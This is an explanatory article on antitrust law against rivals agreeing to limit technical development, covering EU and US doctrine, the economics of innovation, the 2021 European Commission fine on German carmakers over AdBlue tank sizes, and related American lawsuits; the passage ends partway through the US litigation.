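# Agreements to Limit Technical Development as an Antitrust Harm

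## What counts as an illegal limit on technical development

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids rival firms to agree to compete less. In the familiar offences, competitors fix prices, divide up customers, or cut production so that the market price rises. But firms also compete by improving their products, and rivals can agree to stop doing that too. A limit on technical development is an agreement between rivals not to develop, improve or use a technology as far as each would have done alone. Such an agreement can leave prices unchanged, in which case the harm, if any, is that buyers don't get a better product.

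Few antitrust cases rest on limits to technical development alone. The best known is the European Commission's 2021 decision against German carmakers over systems that clean diesel exhaust. Proposals that artificial intelligence companies jointly slow or pause their work have drawn new attention to the subject. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that a coordinated pause could be the most useful safety measure available, and that a court could easily interpret it as an illegal restriction of output.

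### Why rivals would want such a pact

Suppose two firms sell similar products at the same price, and each earns 10. An upgrade costs 3. If only one firm upgrades, it takes 4 of the other's profit.

| | Rival does not upgrade | Rival upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm does not upgrade** | Firm 10, rival 10 | Firm 6, rival 11 |
| **Firm upgrades** | Firm 11, rival 6 | Firm 7, rival 7 |

Two firms each start with 10. If only one upgrades, it pays 3 and takes 4 from its rival, so it ends with 11 and the rival with 6. If both upgrade, each pays 3 and neither takes anything from the other, so each ends with 7. Each firm does better by upgrading whatever the other does (11 rather than 10, or 7 rather than 6), so both upgrade and each loses 3. If they agree not to upgrade, each keeps its 10. Prices are the same in all four outcomes, but the agreement deprives buyers of an improvement that competition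 would have given them at no extra charge.

More generally, a firm upgrades on its own whenever the profit it can take from its rival exceeds the cost of the upgrade. A pact not to upgrade saves each firm that cost, but it is fragile. In this example, a firm that cheats gains 1 and its partner loses 4, so each firm has good reason to watch what the other's engineers are doing.

The example depends on the upgrade moving customers from one firm to the other. If better products brought in enough new buyers to add 5 to each firm's earnings, both would earn 12 after upgrading and neither would want a pact. Firms are therefore most tempted to agree to hold back improvements that would attract customers from rivals but bring little new money into the industry.

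Whether the upgrade benefits society as a whole depends on how much buyers value it. The two upgrades together use resources worth 6. If buyers value the improvement at 10, the pact causes a net loss of 4; if they value it at 5, the pact produces a net gain of 1. Buyers are worse off in both cases, and because competition law is mainly concerned with effects on buyers, the pact is initially suspect in both.

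### Price, output, quality and innovation

Rivals can restrain price, output, the quality of existing products, or innovation, meaning the development of better products. Restraints on quality and innovation overlap. An agreement not to fit a component restrains quality if the firms have already finished developing it, and innovation if they agree not to start work on it.

The difference matters mostly for proof. Prices and sales leave records, and an investigator can compare a degraded product with the one the firms had ready. A product that nobody developed leaves much less to examine, so the case depends on what the firms would have done, and what buyers would have received, without the agreement. That is hard to establish for research, whose results are uncertain even without interference.

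The European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101 of the Treaty* (2023) treat all of these, as well as product variety, as ways firms compete. The Commission defines market power partly as the ability to profitably keep innovation below competitive levels for a time. On that view, competition to improve products or create new ones, known as innovation competition, deserves protection whatever happens to the price of existing products.

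### The European rule: object and effect

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and looser "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Its examples include price fixing (point (a)), market sharing (point (c)), and agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment" (point (b)). A European authority can therefore challenge an agreement not to upgrade without treating it as a disguised limit on output. The authority must still show an anticompetitive object or effect, and how much it must prove depends on which of the two it chooses.

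A restriction by object is an agreement harmful enough by its nature that an authority need not examine its effects. The European Commission accepts that this category is narrow. To classify an agreement this way, an authority looks at its terms, its aims, and its economic and legal setting, including the kind of product involved and how the market works in practice. Experience with similar agreements can justify the classification, but an agreement of a kind no authority has dealt with before can also qualify because of its particular features. The authority may consider the firms' intentions but need not prove them. It also need not show a direct link between the agreement and consumer prices, because Article 101 protects competition itself as well as the immediate interests of buyers.

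At this stage, firms can raise an agreement's benefits only to cast doubt on whether it is harmful enough to belong in the category. The benefits must be demonstrated, significant and specific to the agreement. Gains are weighed against harm only later, under the exemption in Article 101(3), where the firms bear the burden of proof.

A restriction by effect is harder to prove. The authority must show that the agreement has had, or is likely to have, an appreciable adverse impact on at least one dimension of competition, compared with the competition that would have existed without it. The assessment depends partly on the parties' market power and on how many firms outside the agreement are running competing research projects. The Commission considers harm generally unlikely if there are enough such firms.

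One of the Commission's hypothetical cases involves a product that is not yet on the market. Companies A and B have each built a prototype of a new miniature electronic component, and each expects to launch in about 18 months. Nobody else is working on a substitute. They agree to form a joint venture that will finish A's prototype in under a year, and B drops its own. Nobody has sold the component yet, so there are no prices to compare. The Commission still finds a likely restriction of innovation competition, because the venture replaces two independent efforts, both close to launch, with one, and the firms no longer have to compete to launch first. It also doubts that the months saved would make up for the loss of B's version.

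The two firms in the earlier example have a weaker justification than A and B, who at least end up with a product. To condemn the no-upgrade pact by object, an authority would need to prove the agreement and its terms, and explain from the context why the firms would otherwise have competed over the upgrade. To condemn it by effect, the authority would also have to show that the firms would probably have upgraded, that the loss to buyers was appreciable, and that no outsider would have supplied the improvement instead.

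Joint research is usually lawful in Europe, and the Commission often welcomes it. It objects to research agreements whose main purpose is to run a cartel, which might restrict technical development as well as fix prices, limit output or allocate markets. Firms might use a research agreement to delay a technology, to align features of products that the project does not cover, or to cap improvement of the product they are developing together. They can also use technical standards as cover. The law firm A&O Shearman's *Revised EU rules on horizontal cooperation agreements* notes that a sustainability standard can restrict competition by object if firms use it to disguise a limit on quality or innovation. Government approval or encouragement is no defence, although Article 101 does not apply where national legislation requires the conduct.

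### The American rule: three kinds of scrutiny

American law has no counterpart to point (b). Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A violation is a felony, with fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, and prison terms of up to ten years. Those words would literally cover almost any business contract, so the courts apply them only to unreasonable restraints. Over time, judges have developed different levels of scrutiny for deciding which restraints are unreasonable.

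Per se illegality is the harshest standard. The majority in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018) reserved it for a small group of restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Typically only horizontal agreements (those between competitors) qualify, such as price fixing and market allocation. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court does not ask whether it caused harm or was justified. The per se rule is stricter than Europe's similar category of restrictions by object, where firms can still argue about context and seek an exemption.

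Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps. The plaintiff must prove a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale. If the defendant does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit.

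The first step defeats many plaintiffs, as it did in *American Express*. The company's contracts barred merchants from encouraging customers to use other credit cards. The federal government and several states showed that American Express had raised its merchant fees between 2005 and 2010 and had not passed all of the increase on to cardholders as rewards, but they still lost. The Court treated merchants and cardholders as two sides of a single market, noted that the volume of card transactions had grown by 30% from 2008 to 2013, and found no proof that the price of a transaction was above the competitive level. Since evidence of higher fees can fall short, the same test is hard to meet for a plaintiff who complains that a product never appeared and can't point to any change in prices.

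Some parts of the opinion help such a plaintiff, however. The U.S. Supreme Court gave reduced output, higher prices and lower quality as examples of direct evidence of harm. It did not mention innovation, but it did not present the list as complete, and it counted new premium cards from Visa and MasterCard in American Express's favour. A court that credits innovation as a benefit should presumably count its loss as a harm. The Court also noted that horizontal agreements, which are between competitors, raise more obvious dangers than the vertical contracts between American Express and its merchants, so a court may condemn a horizontal agreement without defining the market precisely. One of its examples was a case about withholding a service, in which a group of dentists agreed not to send X-rays to insurance companies.

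The "quick look" falls between these two approaches. A court may presume harm without a full market study when "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that an arrangement hurts customers and markets, as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in *California Dental Ass'n v. Federal Trade Comm'n* (1999). The dentists' association in that case had restricted its members' advertising, and the Court thought the harm was not obvious enough for a quick look. Defendants who face a quick look can still offer a competitive justification, as a federal appeals court explained in a 2023 case about mushroom growers. Syfert's *California Dental Ass'n v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, a digest of later citations, excerpts that explanation.

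The most recent major ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Association v. Alston et al* (2021), made the full rule of reason the presumptive test, even for limits that colleges had jointly placed on what they gave their athletes. The Court also said that a quick look can sometimes show that an agreement does no harm. Christopher Leslie, a law professor, objected in *Disapproval of Quick-Look Approval* (2022) that this turned a tool for condemning obviously bad agreements into one for clearing defendants. The colleges had also argued that they deserved gentler treatment because they existed to educate students. The justices unanimously refused and told them to take arguments for special exemptions to Congress. The rule of reason weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, so a worthy purpose of another kind does not easily count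 in the agreement's favor.

A no-upgrade pact is an agreement between competitors not to compete on something, which supports applying the stricter tests. But judges have far less experience with such pacts than with price fixing, and that experience is much of the justification for condemning an agreement without examining its effects. Official guidance does not currently settle the question. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, as Felstead recounts, and were still working on an update in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

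### Whether more rivalry means more innovation

Presuming harm from a limit on technical development makes sense only if competition would have produced the development. Economists have argued for more than eighty years about whether competition does this, though they have mostly focused on the slightly different question of how many rivals a market needs.

Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), argued that large firms with market power drive technical progress. Research is expensive and risky, so a firm will pay for it only if it expects to keep the profits for a while, and no firm can recover the cost if rivals copy every improvement at once. Kenneth Arrow reached the opposite conclusion in a 1962 paper on the economics of invention. If an invention would let its owner earn 15, a monopolist that already earns 10 gains only 5, because the new profit replaces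 the old, while a firm that earns nothing gains the full 15. If the research costs 8, only the outsider will do it.

Arrow's and Schumpeter's accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Arrow assumed that an inventor could keep others from using the invention for free, and Schumpeter doubted that this was possible under intense competition. The evidence is mixed. In 2005 Philippe Aghion and colleagues compared competition and patenting across British industries and found an inverted-U relationship, in which innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They argued that it rose because firms with similar technology innovate to escape competition with each other, and fell because catching up is no longer profitable for firms that lag behind. Aamir Hashmi repeated the exercise with American data in 2013 and found a mildly negative relationship. Nobody can tell from this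 literature how much innovation a market loses when it goes from five rivals to four.

Competition authorities already have to judge effects on innovation when they review mergers. When the chemical companies Dow and DuPont merged in 2017, the European Commission concluded that the combined firm would have less reason to develop new pesticides than the two had separately. It approved the deal only on condition that DuPont sell a major part of its pesticide business, including most of its pesticide research organisation. Critics could fairly draw on Schumpeter, since a merged firm may be better able to fund research and keep the returns.

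Schumpeter's argument gives little support to a bare pact not to upgrade. He thought market power was tolerable because the hope of pulling ahead gives firms a reason to innovate. In the two-firm example, a firm that upgrades alone earns 11, and the pact forbids either firm to pursue that payoff. The firms are also neck and neck, which is where Aghion and colleagues expect rivalry to do the most good. The unsettled debate over market structure is therefore a reason for caution about mergers and joint ventures, but a much weaker reason for caution about an agreement that only stops firms from improving the product.

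If rivals could copy an upgrade so quickly that it cost 3 but won only 2 of profit from them, neither firm would upgrade alone, and a pact not to upgrade would restrict nothing. Without a pact, rivals may also spend twice on the same discovery, and they might put the money a pact saves into research that buyers value more. The European Commission gives little weight to these savings unless the firms can show that fewer research efforts will bring products to market sooner or make success more likely. A pact that simply stops the work can hardly meet that condition.

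## The European decision against German carmakers, 2021

On 8 July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875,189,000 because they had agreed with Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz cars, to limit how well their diesel cars would clean their exhaust. Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche also took part, so most accounts refer to five carmakers. Daimler had reported the cartel and paid nothing. The Commission had never before fined a cartel for limiting technical development alone. *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), the Polish version of the Commission's official summary of the decision, states that the case concerns only technical coordination, not prices, costs or quantities.

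### How AdBlue cleans diesel exhaust

The heat inside a diesel engine makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine into nitrogen oxides, or NOx, which irritate the lungs and help form smog. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of the NOx after it leaves the engine. The car injects AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the hot exhaust, where the urea breaks down into ammonia. The ammonia then reacts with the NOx in a catalytic converter to form harmless nitrogen and water. Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*, a law firm's note on the case, puts the cut in NOx at 90%.

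The reaction uses up the ammonia, so a car's supply of AdBlue limits how much NOx it can remove. Injecting more AdBlue removes more NOx up to a point, beyond which unused ammonia escapes through the tailpipe. But the more AdBlue a car injects, the sooner somebody must refill its tank. The distance a car can drive between refills equals the tank size divided by the AdBlue used per kilometre, so anyone who knows two of these figures can work out the third.

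The carmakers assumed in 2009 that an average car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres. The first two rows below use those figures, and the last two show what happens if a carmaker chooses to inject more.

| AdBlue used per 1,000 km | Range on a 10-litre tank | Tank needed to drive 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 litres | 12,500 km | 8 litres |
| 1.0 litres | 10,000 km | 10 litres |
| 1.5 litres | about 6,700 km | 15 litres |
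| 2.0 litres | 5,000 km | 20 litres |

A carmaker that wants to double the dose must therefore either make drivers refill twice as often or fit a tank twice the size. Drivers dislike refilling, and a bigger tank takes up space and adds weight, which raises fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. Carmakers acting independently might weigh these drawbacks differently, and one might decide that a cleaner car was worth a bigger tank.

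### What the carmakers agreed

European law introduced minimum standards for NOx emissions from cars in 2007, to take effect in stages. SCR was one way to meet them. According to Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary on the case, *Uncharted legal territory*, engineers from the five carmakers met regularly to work on SCR, in meetings they called "circles of five". Much of this work was legitimate. Cleary Gottlieb's *EU Competition Law Newsletter* (2021) notes that the Commission itself credited the cooperation with producing SCR systems.

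The infringement began on 25 June 2009, when Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen agreed at a meeting to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe, with a range of 10,000 kilometres between refills. They estimated that this meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres for most manufacturers. In 2011 they confirmed that they would move to smaller tanks, and so to shorter refill intervals, in the medium term. They kept coordinating planned tank sizes and ranges until 1 October 2014, when they acknowledged at another meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank. The Commission treated that failure as the end of the infringement.

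The carmakers' coordination on AdBlue tank sizes was serious because of their understanding about exhaust cleaning. They knew that in some real driving conditions, and in various models, more AdBlue would remove more NOx than the rules required. They also agreed on how to read data showing that AdBlue consumption would rise as the rules tightened. Knowing this, according to the European Commission, they signalled to each other that they would not aim for over-fulfilment, meaning performance beyond the legal minimum. They exchanged tank sizes, ranges and assumed average AdBlue consumption for various models. They also discussed whether to sell cars that met future requirements before those took effect.

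Suppose BMW was deciding in 2010 whether to build a diesel that was cleaner than the law required. If it didn't know Daimler's plans, it would have to consider that Daimler might launch such a car first and win over buyers who cared about pollution. That risk would give BMW a reason to spend money on a bigger tank for exhaust-cleaning fluid and a higher dose. Once Daimler indicated that it would stop at the legal minimum, BMW would have much less reason to do so. According to Euronews (2021), the agreement eliminated the threat that one carmaker would clean exhaust better than the others.

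The technical data made such assurances easier to believe. A carmaker that secretly planned a much higher dose would have to fit a larger tank or accept a shorter range between refills, and its rivals could see either one in the figures they exchanged. The carmakers did not need to spy on each other because their engineers were already meeting.

Despite their deal on tanks, the carmakers never introduced uniform tanks or ranges, and the tanks they installed were much larger than the sizes they had discussed. In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, BMW spokesman Michael Rebstock said the talks had no influence on the company's product decisions. BMW had expected the oil industry to build a network of AdBlue pumps. When it became clear that this wouldn't happen soon, BMW designed tanks and ranges well above the agreed dimensions and fitted most of its vehicles with two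 tanks.

BMW's bigger tanks are decent evidence that the tank agreement did not bind it, but weaker evidence of how well its cars cleaned their exhaust. A car with a 20-litre AdBlue tank can travel 20,000 kilometres between refills at a dose of 1.0 litre per 1,000 kilometres, or 10,000 kilometres at twice that dose. BMW said it fitted the bigger tanks to spare customers the trouble of refilling, which suggests that it used the extra capacity for range. BMW also said that its cars performed excellently in real driving while using less AdBlue than competing models, because it combined SCR with a second device that stores NOx. The Commission made no finding on how well any manufacturer's cars cleaned their exhaust.

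### Why the Commission did not have to prove any effect

The European Commission classified the conduct as a restriction by object. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter its competition department sent to the carmakers on the day of the decision, sets out the core of the reasoning. According to the letter, the conduct was "by its very nature capable of restricting competition" over tank sizes, refill ranges and NOx cleaning beyond what the rules required. It could therefore limit technical development in NOx cleaning and, as a result, customer choice.

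The argument starts from the contacts between the carmakers, who agreed on tank sizes and ranges, reached a common understanding about AdBlue consumption, and exchanged commercially sensitive information about both. Because the law also covers concerted practices, it was enough that they had replaced uncertainty about each other's plans with shared expectations. The Commission didn't need a signed contract in which they agreed to emit as much as the law allowed.

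The Commission then had to show that the firms could have competed over the things they coordinated. It regarded both the refill range and cleaning beyond the legal minimum as product characteristics that matter to customers. The carmakers knew that their existing technology could clean better than the law required if it injected more of the liquid it already used. The Commission therefore did not have to speculate about whether an invention would have worked, as it would for an agreement about research whose outcome nobody can predict.

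Finally, the Commission relied on Article 101(1)(b), the clause on technical development. The clause supports the decision but is not enough on its own, because it doesn't make every limit on technical development a restriction by object. An agreement to divide up research tasks also limits what each firm develops, and it is often lawful. The case for a restriction by object therefore depends mainly on the context, in which rivals with a working technology told each other that they would not use it to do better than the law required.

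Once the Commission had classified the conduct as an infringement by object, it did not have to show an effect on prices. Customers had allegedly lost the chance to buy a cleaner car, or one that needed AdBlue refills less often, at whatever price competition would have set. It also did not matter that the carmakers had ignored the agreed tank sizes, because firms can commit an infringement by object without implementing their agreement, as Wolters Kluwer explains. To prove a restriction by effect, the Commission would have had to estimate how much AdBlue each carmaker would have injected without the contacts.

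In an earlier case, the Commission charged the chemical companies Honeywell and DuPont in October 2014 over their cooperation on a new refrigerant for car air conditioning. According to Cleary Gottlieb, it alleged that the cooperation had restrictive effects, including a limit on technical development. The Commission closed the case three years later, after assessing the evidence and after three complainants had withdrawn. This helps explain the appeal of an object finding, which requires no proof of effects, although one abandoned case doesn't show that effects are impossible to prove.

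A carmaker could comply with every emission rule and still infringe competition law by agreeing with its rivals to go no further. Emission limits set only the minimum a manufacturer must do to sell a car, so manufacturers compete over cleaning exhaust by doing more than the limits require. The Commission accused the carmakers of avoiding that competition. It did not determine whether their cars met the standards or cleaned better than required, because the answer would not have changed the result.

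The case differs from the Volkswagen scandal that broke in 2015, which concerned defeat devices. These detect an official test and make a car clean its exhaust less on the road than in the laboratory. According to *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations*, CleanTechnica's reprint of the Commission's press release, there were no indications that the carmakers had coordinated the use of such devices.

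### What the Commission dropped and what it allowed

The Commission's original charges, from April 2019, were considerably broader, covering SCR systems from 2006 to 2014 and particle filters for petrol cars from 2009 to 2014. The Commission suspected that the carmakers had colluded to limit the development and introduction of these filters, which trap soot from petrol engines with direct injection. It dropped the filter charges because it did not have enough evidence.

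BMW said the Commission also dropped an allegation that the carmakers had jointly developed software to restrict AdBlue dosing. BMW had set aside about €1.4 billion for a possible fine after the 2019 charges. It released about €1 billion of that in May 2021, after the Commission had dropped most of its allegations.

Because the case was novel, the European Commission also sent the carmakers a letter listing eight parts of their cooperation that it did not object to.

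| What the carmakers did together | Why the Commission's competition department did not object |
|---|---|
| Developed a software platform for AdBlue dosing | Each carmaker enters its own data for each model, and the platform as such does not appear to make SCR less effective |
| Focused joint development on liquid SCR systems | Each carmaker remains free to develop and sell other NOx-cleaning technology |
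| Standardised the AdBlue filler neck | All bottles and pumps fit all cars, which saves money, with no apparent harm to cleaning |
| Wrote joint specifications for SCR parts | The specifications set minimum quality, and each carmaker can ask for more |
| Discussed quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can offer one product that suits every car, with no apparent harm to cleaning |
| Discussed how cars should warn drivers to refill | Buyers do not appear to choose cars by their warnings, and a common system helps people who switch cars |
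| Discussed a supply network for AdBlue | Drivers need somewhere to refill, and the carmakers may share demand data only in anonymous, aggregated form |
| Prepared a common position on future emission laws | The carmakers may try to influence legislation together, but must not use the talks to coordinate what they do in the market |

Of the cooperation the Commission allowed, the dosing software comes closest to the conduct it punished. The carmakers jointly built the software platform that controls how much AdBlue a car injects, but each manufacturer sets the dose when it enters the data for a particular model. One of them could therefore still decide to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the rest. If the carmakers had also agreed on the data, the Commission's reason for allowing the platform would no longer have applied.

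The joint specifications for parts illustrate the same concern by contrast. An agreed minimum raises the quality of the worst products but leaves every firm free to make better ones. The understanding about over-fulfilment instead discouraged firms from exceeding a minimum that the law had already set.

The Commission's reasoning depends mostly on whether a firm stays free to outdo its partners, and whether what they share affects exhaust cleaning or anything else buyers use to choose between cars. Wolters Kluwer's summary, that firms may cooperate but may not limit the full potential of any technology, is too simple because standards always close off some options. By concentrating their joint work on liquid SCR systems, the carmakers presumably gave less attention to the alternatives, and the Commission accepted this because each of them could still pursue the alternatives alone.

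The letter gives limited protection, however. It expresses the views of the competition department and is not a decision of the Commission. The department stated only that it saw no reason to investigate further on the information it had, and did not declare the conduct legal.

### How the Commission set the fine

To calculate the fines, the Commission started with each company's sales of new diesel cars with SCR in the European Economic Area in 2013, the last full year of the infringement. It took 16% of those sales, a percentage chosen to reflect the nature and geographic scope of the conduct, and multiplied the result by 5.27, the length of the infringement in years (1,925 days). It then added an "entry fee" of another 16% of the 2013 sales, regardless of the infringement's duration, to deter firms from joining cartels at all.

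These percentages add up to slightly more than one year's relevant sales. The Commission found no aggravating circumstances and reduced the fines by 20% because it had not previously fined a cartel solely for an infringement of Article 101(1)(b). BMW received a further 10% reduction for settling. Its final fine of €372,827,000 implies relevant sales of about €516 million.

| Step for BMW | Approximate result |
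|---|---|
| Relevant sales in 2013 (implied by the fine) | €516.2 million |
| 16% of those sales | €82.6 million |
| Multiplied by 5.27 | €435.2 million |
| Plus an entry fee of €82.6 million | €517.8 million |
| Minus 20% for novelty | €414.3 million |
| Minus 10% for settling | €372.8 million |

The Commission fined Volkswagen €502,362,000, even after a 45% reduction for its cooperation, so Volkswagen's relevant sales must have been much larger than BMW's. Volkswagen had applied for leniency (a lower fine in exchange for evidence) in July 2016, about seven months after Daimler. The Commission held Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche jointly liable for €466,172,000, and Volkswagen and Audi alone for the remaining €36,190,000.

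Daimler applied for immunity in December 2015 and was the first to provide the necessary evidence. This saved it a fine of about €727 million, more than either of the other companies had to pay. Firms have a strong incentive to confess even when they disagree about whether they did anything serious. BMW was the only one of the three that didn't seek leniency, and Rebstock presented this as a matter of principle, since BMW considered the allegations exaggerated. Immunity protects a company only from the Commission's fine. Customers can still sue it for damages, and national courts must accept the decision's finding that the infringement took place.

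The size of the novelty discount was controversial. It saved BMW about €93 million, but BMW objected that the Commission had still applied its standards for classic cartels to what BMW called uncharted territory. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's alert *EU Commission Breaks New Ground by Fining German Carmakers* notes that in earlier novel cases the Commission had imposed symbolic fines or none. For example, it did not fine Motorola in a case about patents essential to a mobile phone standard, where it had no earlier decisions to cite and national courts had disagreed.

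The Commission replied, in effect, that the carmakers had less excuse because the Treaty expressly prohibits limits on technical development. Wolters Kluwer finds this convincing and adds that the fining guidelines apply to every kind of infringement, including new ones. That answers the objection that the Commission had no basis for its calculation, but it doesn't explain why 20% was the right discount, and the carmakers could not have predicted that figure from the guidelines.

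### The limits of the precedent

No EU court has reviewed the Commission's reasoning, because the carmakers settled. In a settlement, companies acknowledge that they took part in a cartel and accept liability, and the Commission uses a shorter procedure and reduces their fines by 10%. The carmakers knew the case against them before settlement talks began in February 2021, because they had received the full charges in 2019, gained access to the relevant parts of the Commission's file and replied in writing. They could still have appealed after settling, but companies that have admitted liability rarely do.

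The carmakers' admissions are fairly weak evidence of whether the legal theory was correct. BMW agreed to settle after the Commission withdrew most of its allegations, when the likely fine was a fraction of what BMW had feared. It described its offence as "excessive transparency" in discussions with competitors, which sounds much milder than a cartel to hold back clean technology. A company in that position may well pay even if it thinks it could win in court.

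A settlement also leaves less reasoning for later cases to build on. Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal (2020) observed that the Commission's settlement decision against truck makers described the infringement much more briefly than it would have after contested proceedings. Bo Vesterdorf, a former president of the EU General Court, called the wider trend "worrying" in Herbert Smith Freehills' *Cartel Intel interview with Bo Vesterdorf* (2021), because so many settlements leave the Commission to resolve legal questions without a court. How to treat limits on technical development is one such question that would have benefited from a judgment.

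The object finding is open to criticism. Wilson Sonsini sees a tension between the Commission's discount for novelty and its argument that the conduct was illegal by its very nature. The two positions are compatible in principle, since an agreement can be plainly harmful even if nobody has been fined for a similar one. But the lack of earlier cases weakens the argument for skipping an analysis of effects. *The cartelization of innovation*, a comment on the earlier charges by the law firm Bristows, noted that courts had already significantly tested the boundaries of object restrictions, so the carmakers would have had grounds to contest the finding.

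The carmakers might have first defended the agreement by citing the benefits of small tanks. The Commission acknowledged that smaller tanks leave more space in the car and reduce its weight, which lowers fuel consumption and carbon dioxide emissions. BMW also argued that the talks were meant to help create a convenient refilling network, without which SCR could not have spread. Neither benefit seems to have required the agreement. Any carmaker that thought a small tank was better could have fitted one without asking its rivals, and the oil industry could have planned its pumps from the aggregated demand data that the Commission allowed. Neither benefit explains why the carmakers had to reassure each other about over-fulfilment.

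It is harder to say whether they would have competed to exceed the limits at all. The driver of a cleaner diesel has to accept a larger tank or more frequent refills, while most of the benefit goes to other people who breathe the air. If few buyers cared about NOx, each carmaker might have stopped at the legal minimum on its own, and the understanding would have changed nothing. However, firms with no temptation to exceed the minimum would have had little reason to tell each other that they wouldn't, although engineers do also tell each other things that everyone already assumes. Because the Commission found a restriction by object, it did not have to determine whether the understanding had made a difference, and economists tried to estimate the harm only later.

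Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, presented the decision as a contribution to the Green Deal, the EU's climate and environment programme. Vesterdorf criticised this framing, saying that competition policy should not be driven primarily by sustainability because the EU has other legal means to pursue it. That is a reasonable view about priorities, but it is a weak objection to this decision, whose reasoning would apply equally to carmakers who agreed not to exceed the legal minimum standard for brakes.

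Vesterdorf was more concerned that large fines might deter useful technical cooperation, and he described distinguishing it from collusion as a delicate balancing of pros and cons. Law firms did urge caution. For example, Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) advised businesses to manage antitrust risk before and during any technical cooperation with competitors. A fine is meant to deter, but it does harm if engineers stop discussing filler necks for fear of being accused of colluding over emissions. The Commission's letter should reduce that risk, at least for cooperation that closely resembles the carmakers'.

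Vesterdorf did not consider the case a one-off, and the Commission has since generalized the principle. Its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors give an example that closely follows the carmakers' conduct. Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines* explains that competitors restrict competition by object if they agree to limit technological development to the minimum sustainability standards the law requires, instead of cooperating to exceed them. Companies can no longer claim to be surprised by the theory, so a second cartel of this kind would have a much weaker case for a novelty discount. But the guidelines state the Commission's view of the law, which the EU courts can reject.

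## The same carmakers before American and Korean authorities, and what the agreement cost

The European Commission could fine the German carmakers without showing that anyone had lost money. American car buyers and dealers who sued over much of the same conduct had to show more, and they lost. Korea's competition authority fined the carmakers in 2023, but it focused on software rather than tank sizes. Economists who estimated the agreement's cost found that people who bought the cars probably gained from it.

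### The American lawsuits

In 2017, after reports that European authorities were investigating the carmakers, consumers and car dealers began filing class actions in courts around the United States. The plaintiffs claimed billions of dollars, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that worked for the defence. The cases ended up before Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco who had already handled the class actions over Volkswagen's diesel cars.

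The plaintiffs at first alleged that the carmakers had spent two decades slowing innovation across entire vehicles. Their only specific examples were an agreement on the size of AdBlue tanks and another that convertible roofs should open and close only below 31 miles per hour. Judge Breyer dismissed the complaints in June 2019 because agreements on two "niche" features couldn't support a claim of conspiracy over the whole car. He also thought that Volkswagen's and Daimler's confessions to the European authorities were too vague to help the plaintiffs.

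Breyer was applying a standard that the Supreme Court set in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Plaintiffs in American courts normally get to see a defendant's internal documents only if their complaint survives a motion to dismiss, which requires enough facts to make the claim plausible. The judge assumes that those facts are true, but need not accept the conclusions the plaintiff draws from them. In a cartel case, the plaintiff has to explain who agreed to what, with whom, where and when, or describe behaviour that makes little sense without an agreement. If the facts fit independent decisions just as well, the judge dismisses the case. This test is hard to meet for plaintiffs who suspect a secret agreement, because most of the evidence is in the defendants' files.

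Both groups filed again. The consumers narrowed their case to AdBlue, while the dealers alleged a "no arms race" pact, under which the carmakers avoided competing on technology to keep their market shares the same. On 31 March 2020, the US District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the two complaints for different reasons in *In re German Automotive Manufacturers Antitrust Litigation*.

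| Alleged agreement | Did the plaintiffs plausibly allege it? | Why the claim failed |
|---|---|---|
| AdBlue doses and tank sizes | Yes | They did not define a plausible market in which it restrained competition |
| "No arms race" on technology generally | No | A few narrow examples could not support so broad a pact |
| Holding back electric cars | No | The carmakers had an innocent reason to favour diesel |
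| A shared formula for buying steel | Breyer assumed it existed | It probably lowered costs, so the dealers had not shown any injury |

The electric car claim illustrates the *Twombly* standard. The dealers had no direct evidence of an agreement, so they argued that the carmakers' weak investment in electric cars implied one. But they also alleged in their complaint that the carmakers had already invested heavily in diesel engines, which would give each of them an independent reason to neglect electric cars. Audi, BMW and Porsche had also sold electric or hybrid cars in 2013 and 2014. The dealers replied that these cars were not advanced enough, so they were inferring a conspiracy from the carmakers' failure to build better ones.

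The steel claim had the opposite weakness. Breyer was willing to assume the carmakers had unlawfully agreed on a formula for adjusting the price they paid for steel. But buyers who coordinate usually pay less, and cheaper steel would tend to help people who buy cars. The dealers argued that the carmakers had agreed to pay more, but couldn't explain why the formula would have had that effect.

### Why the AdBlue claim failed

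The AdBlue claim got further than the others. The plaintiffs named the managers involved, said when and where they met, and quoted from their discussions. Breyer accepted that they had plausibly alleged an agreement on both the dose and the tank size. They still had to persuade him that the agreement unreasonably restrained trade.

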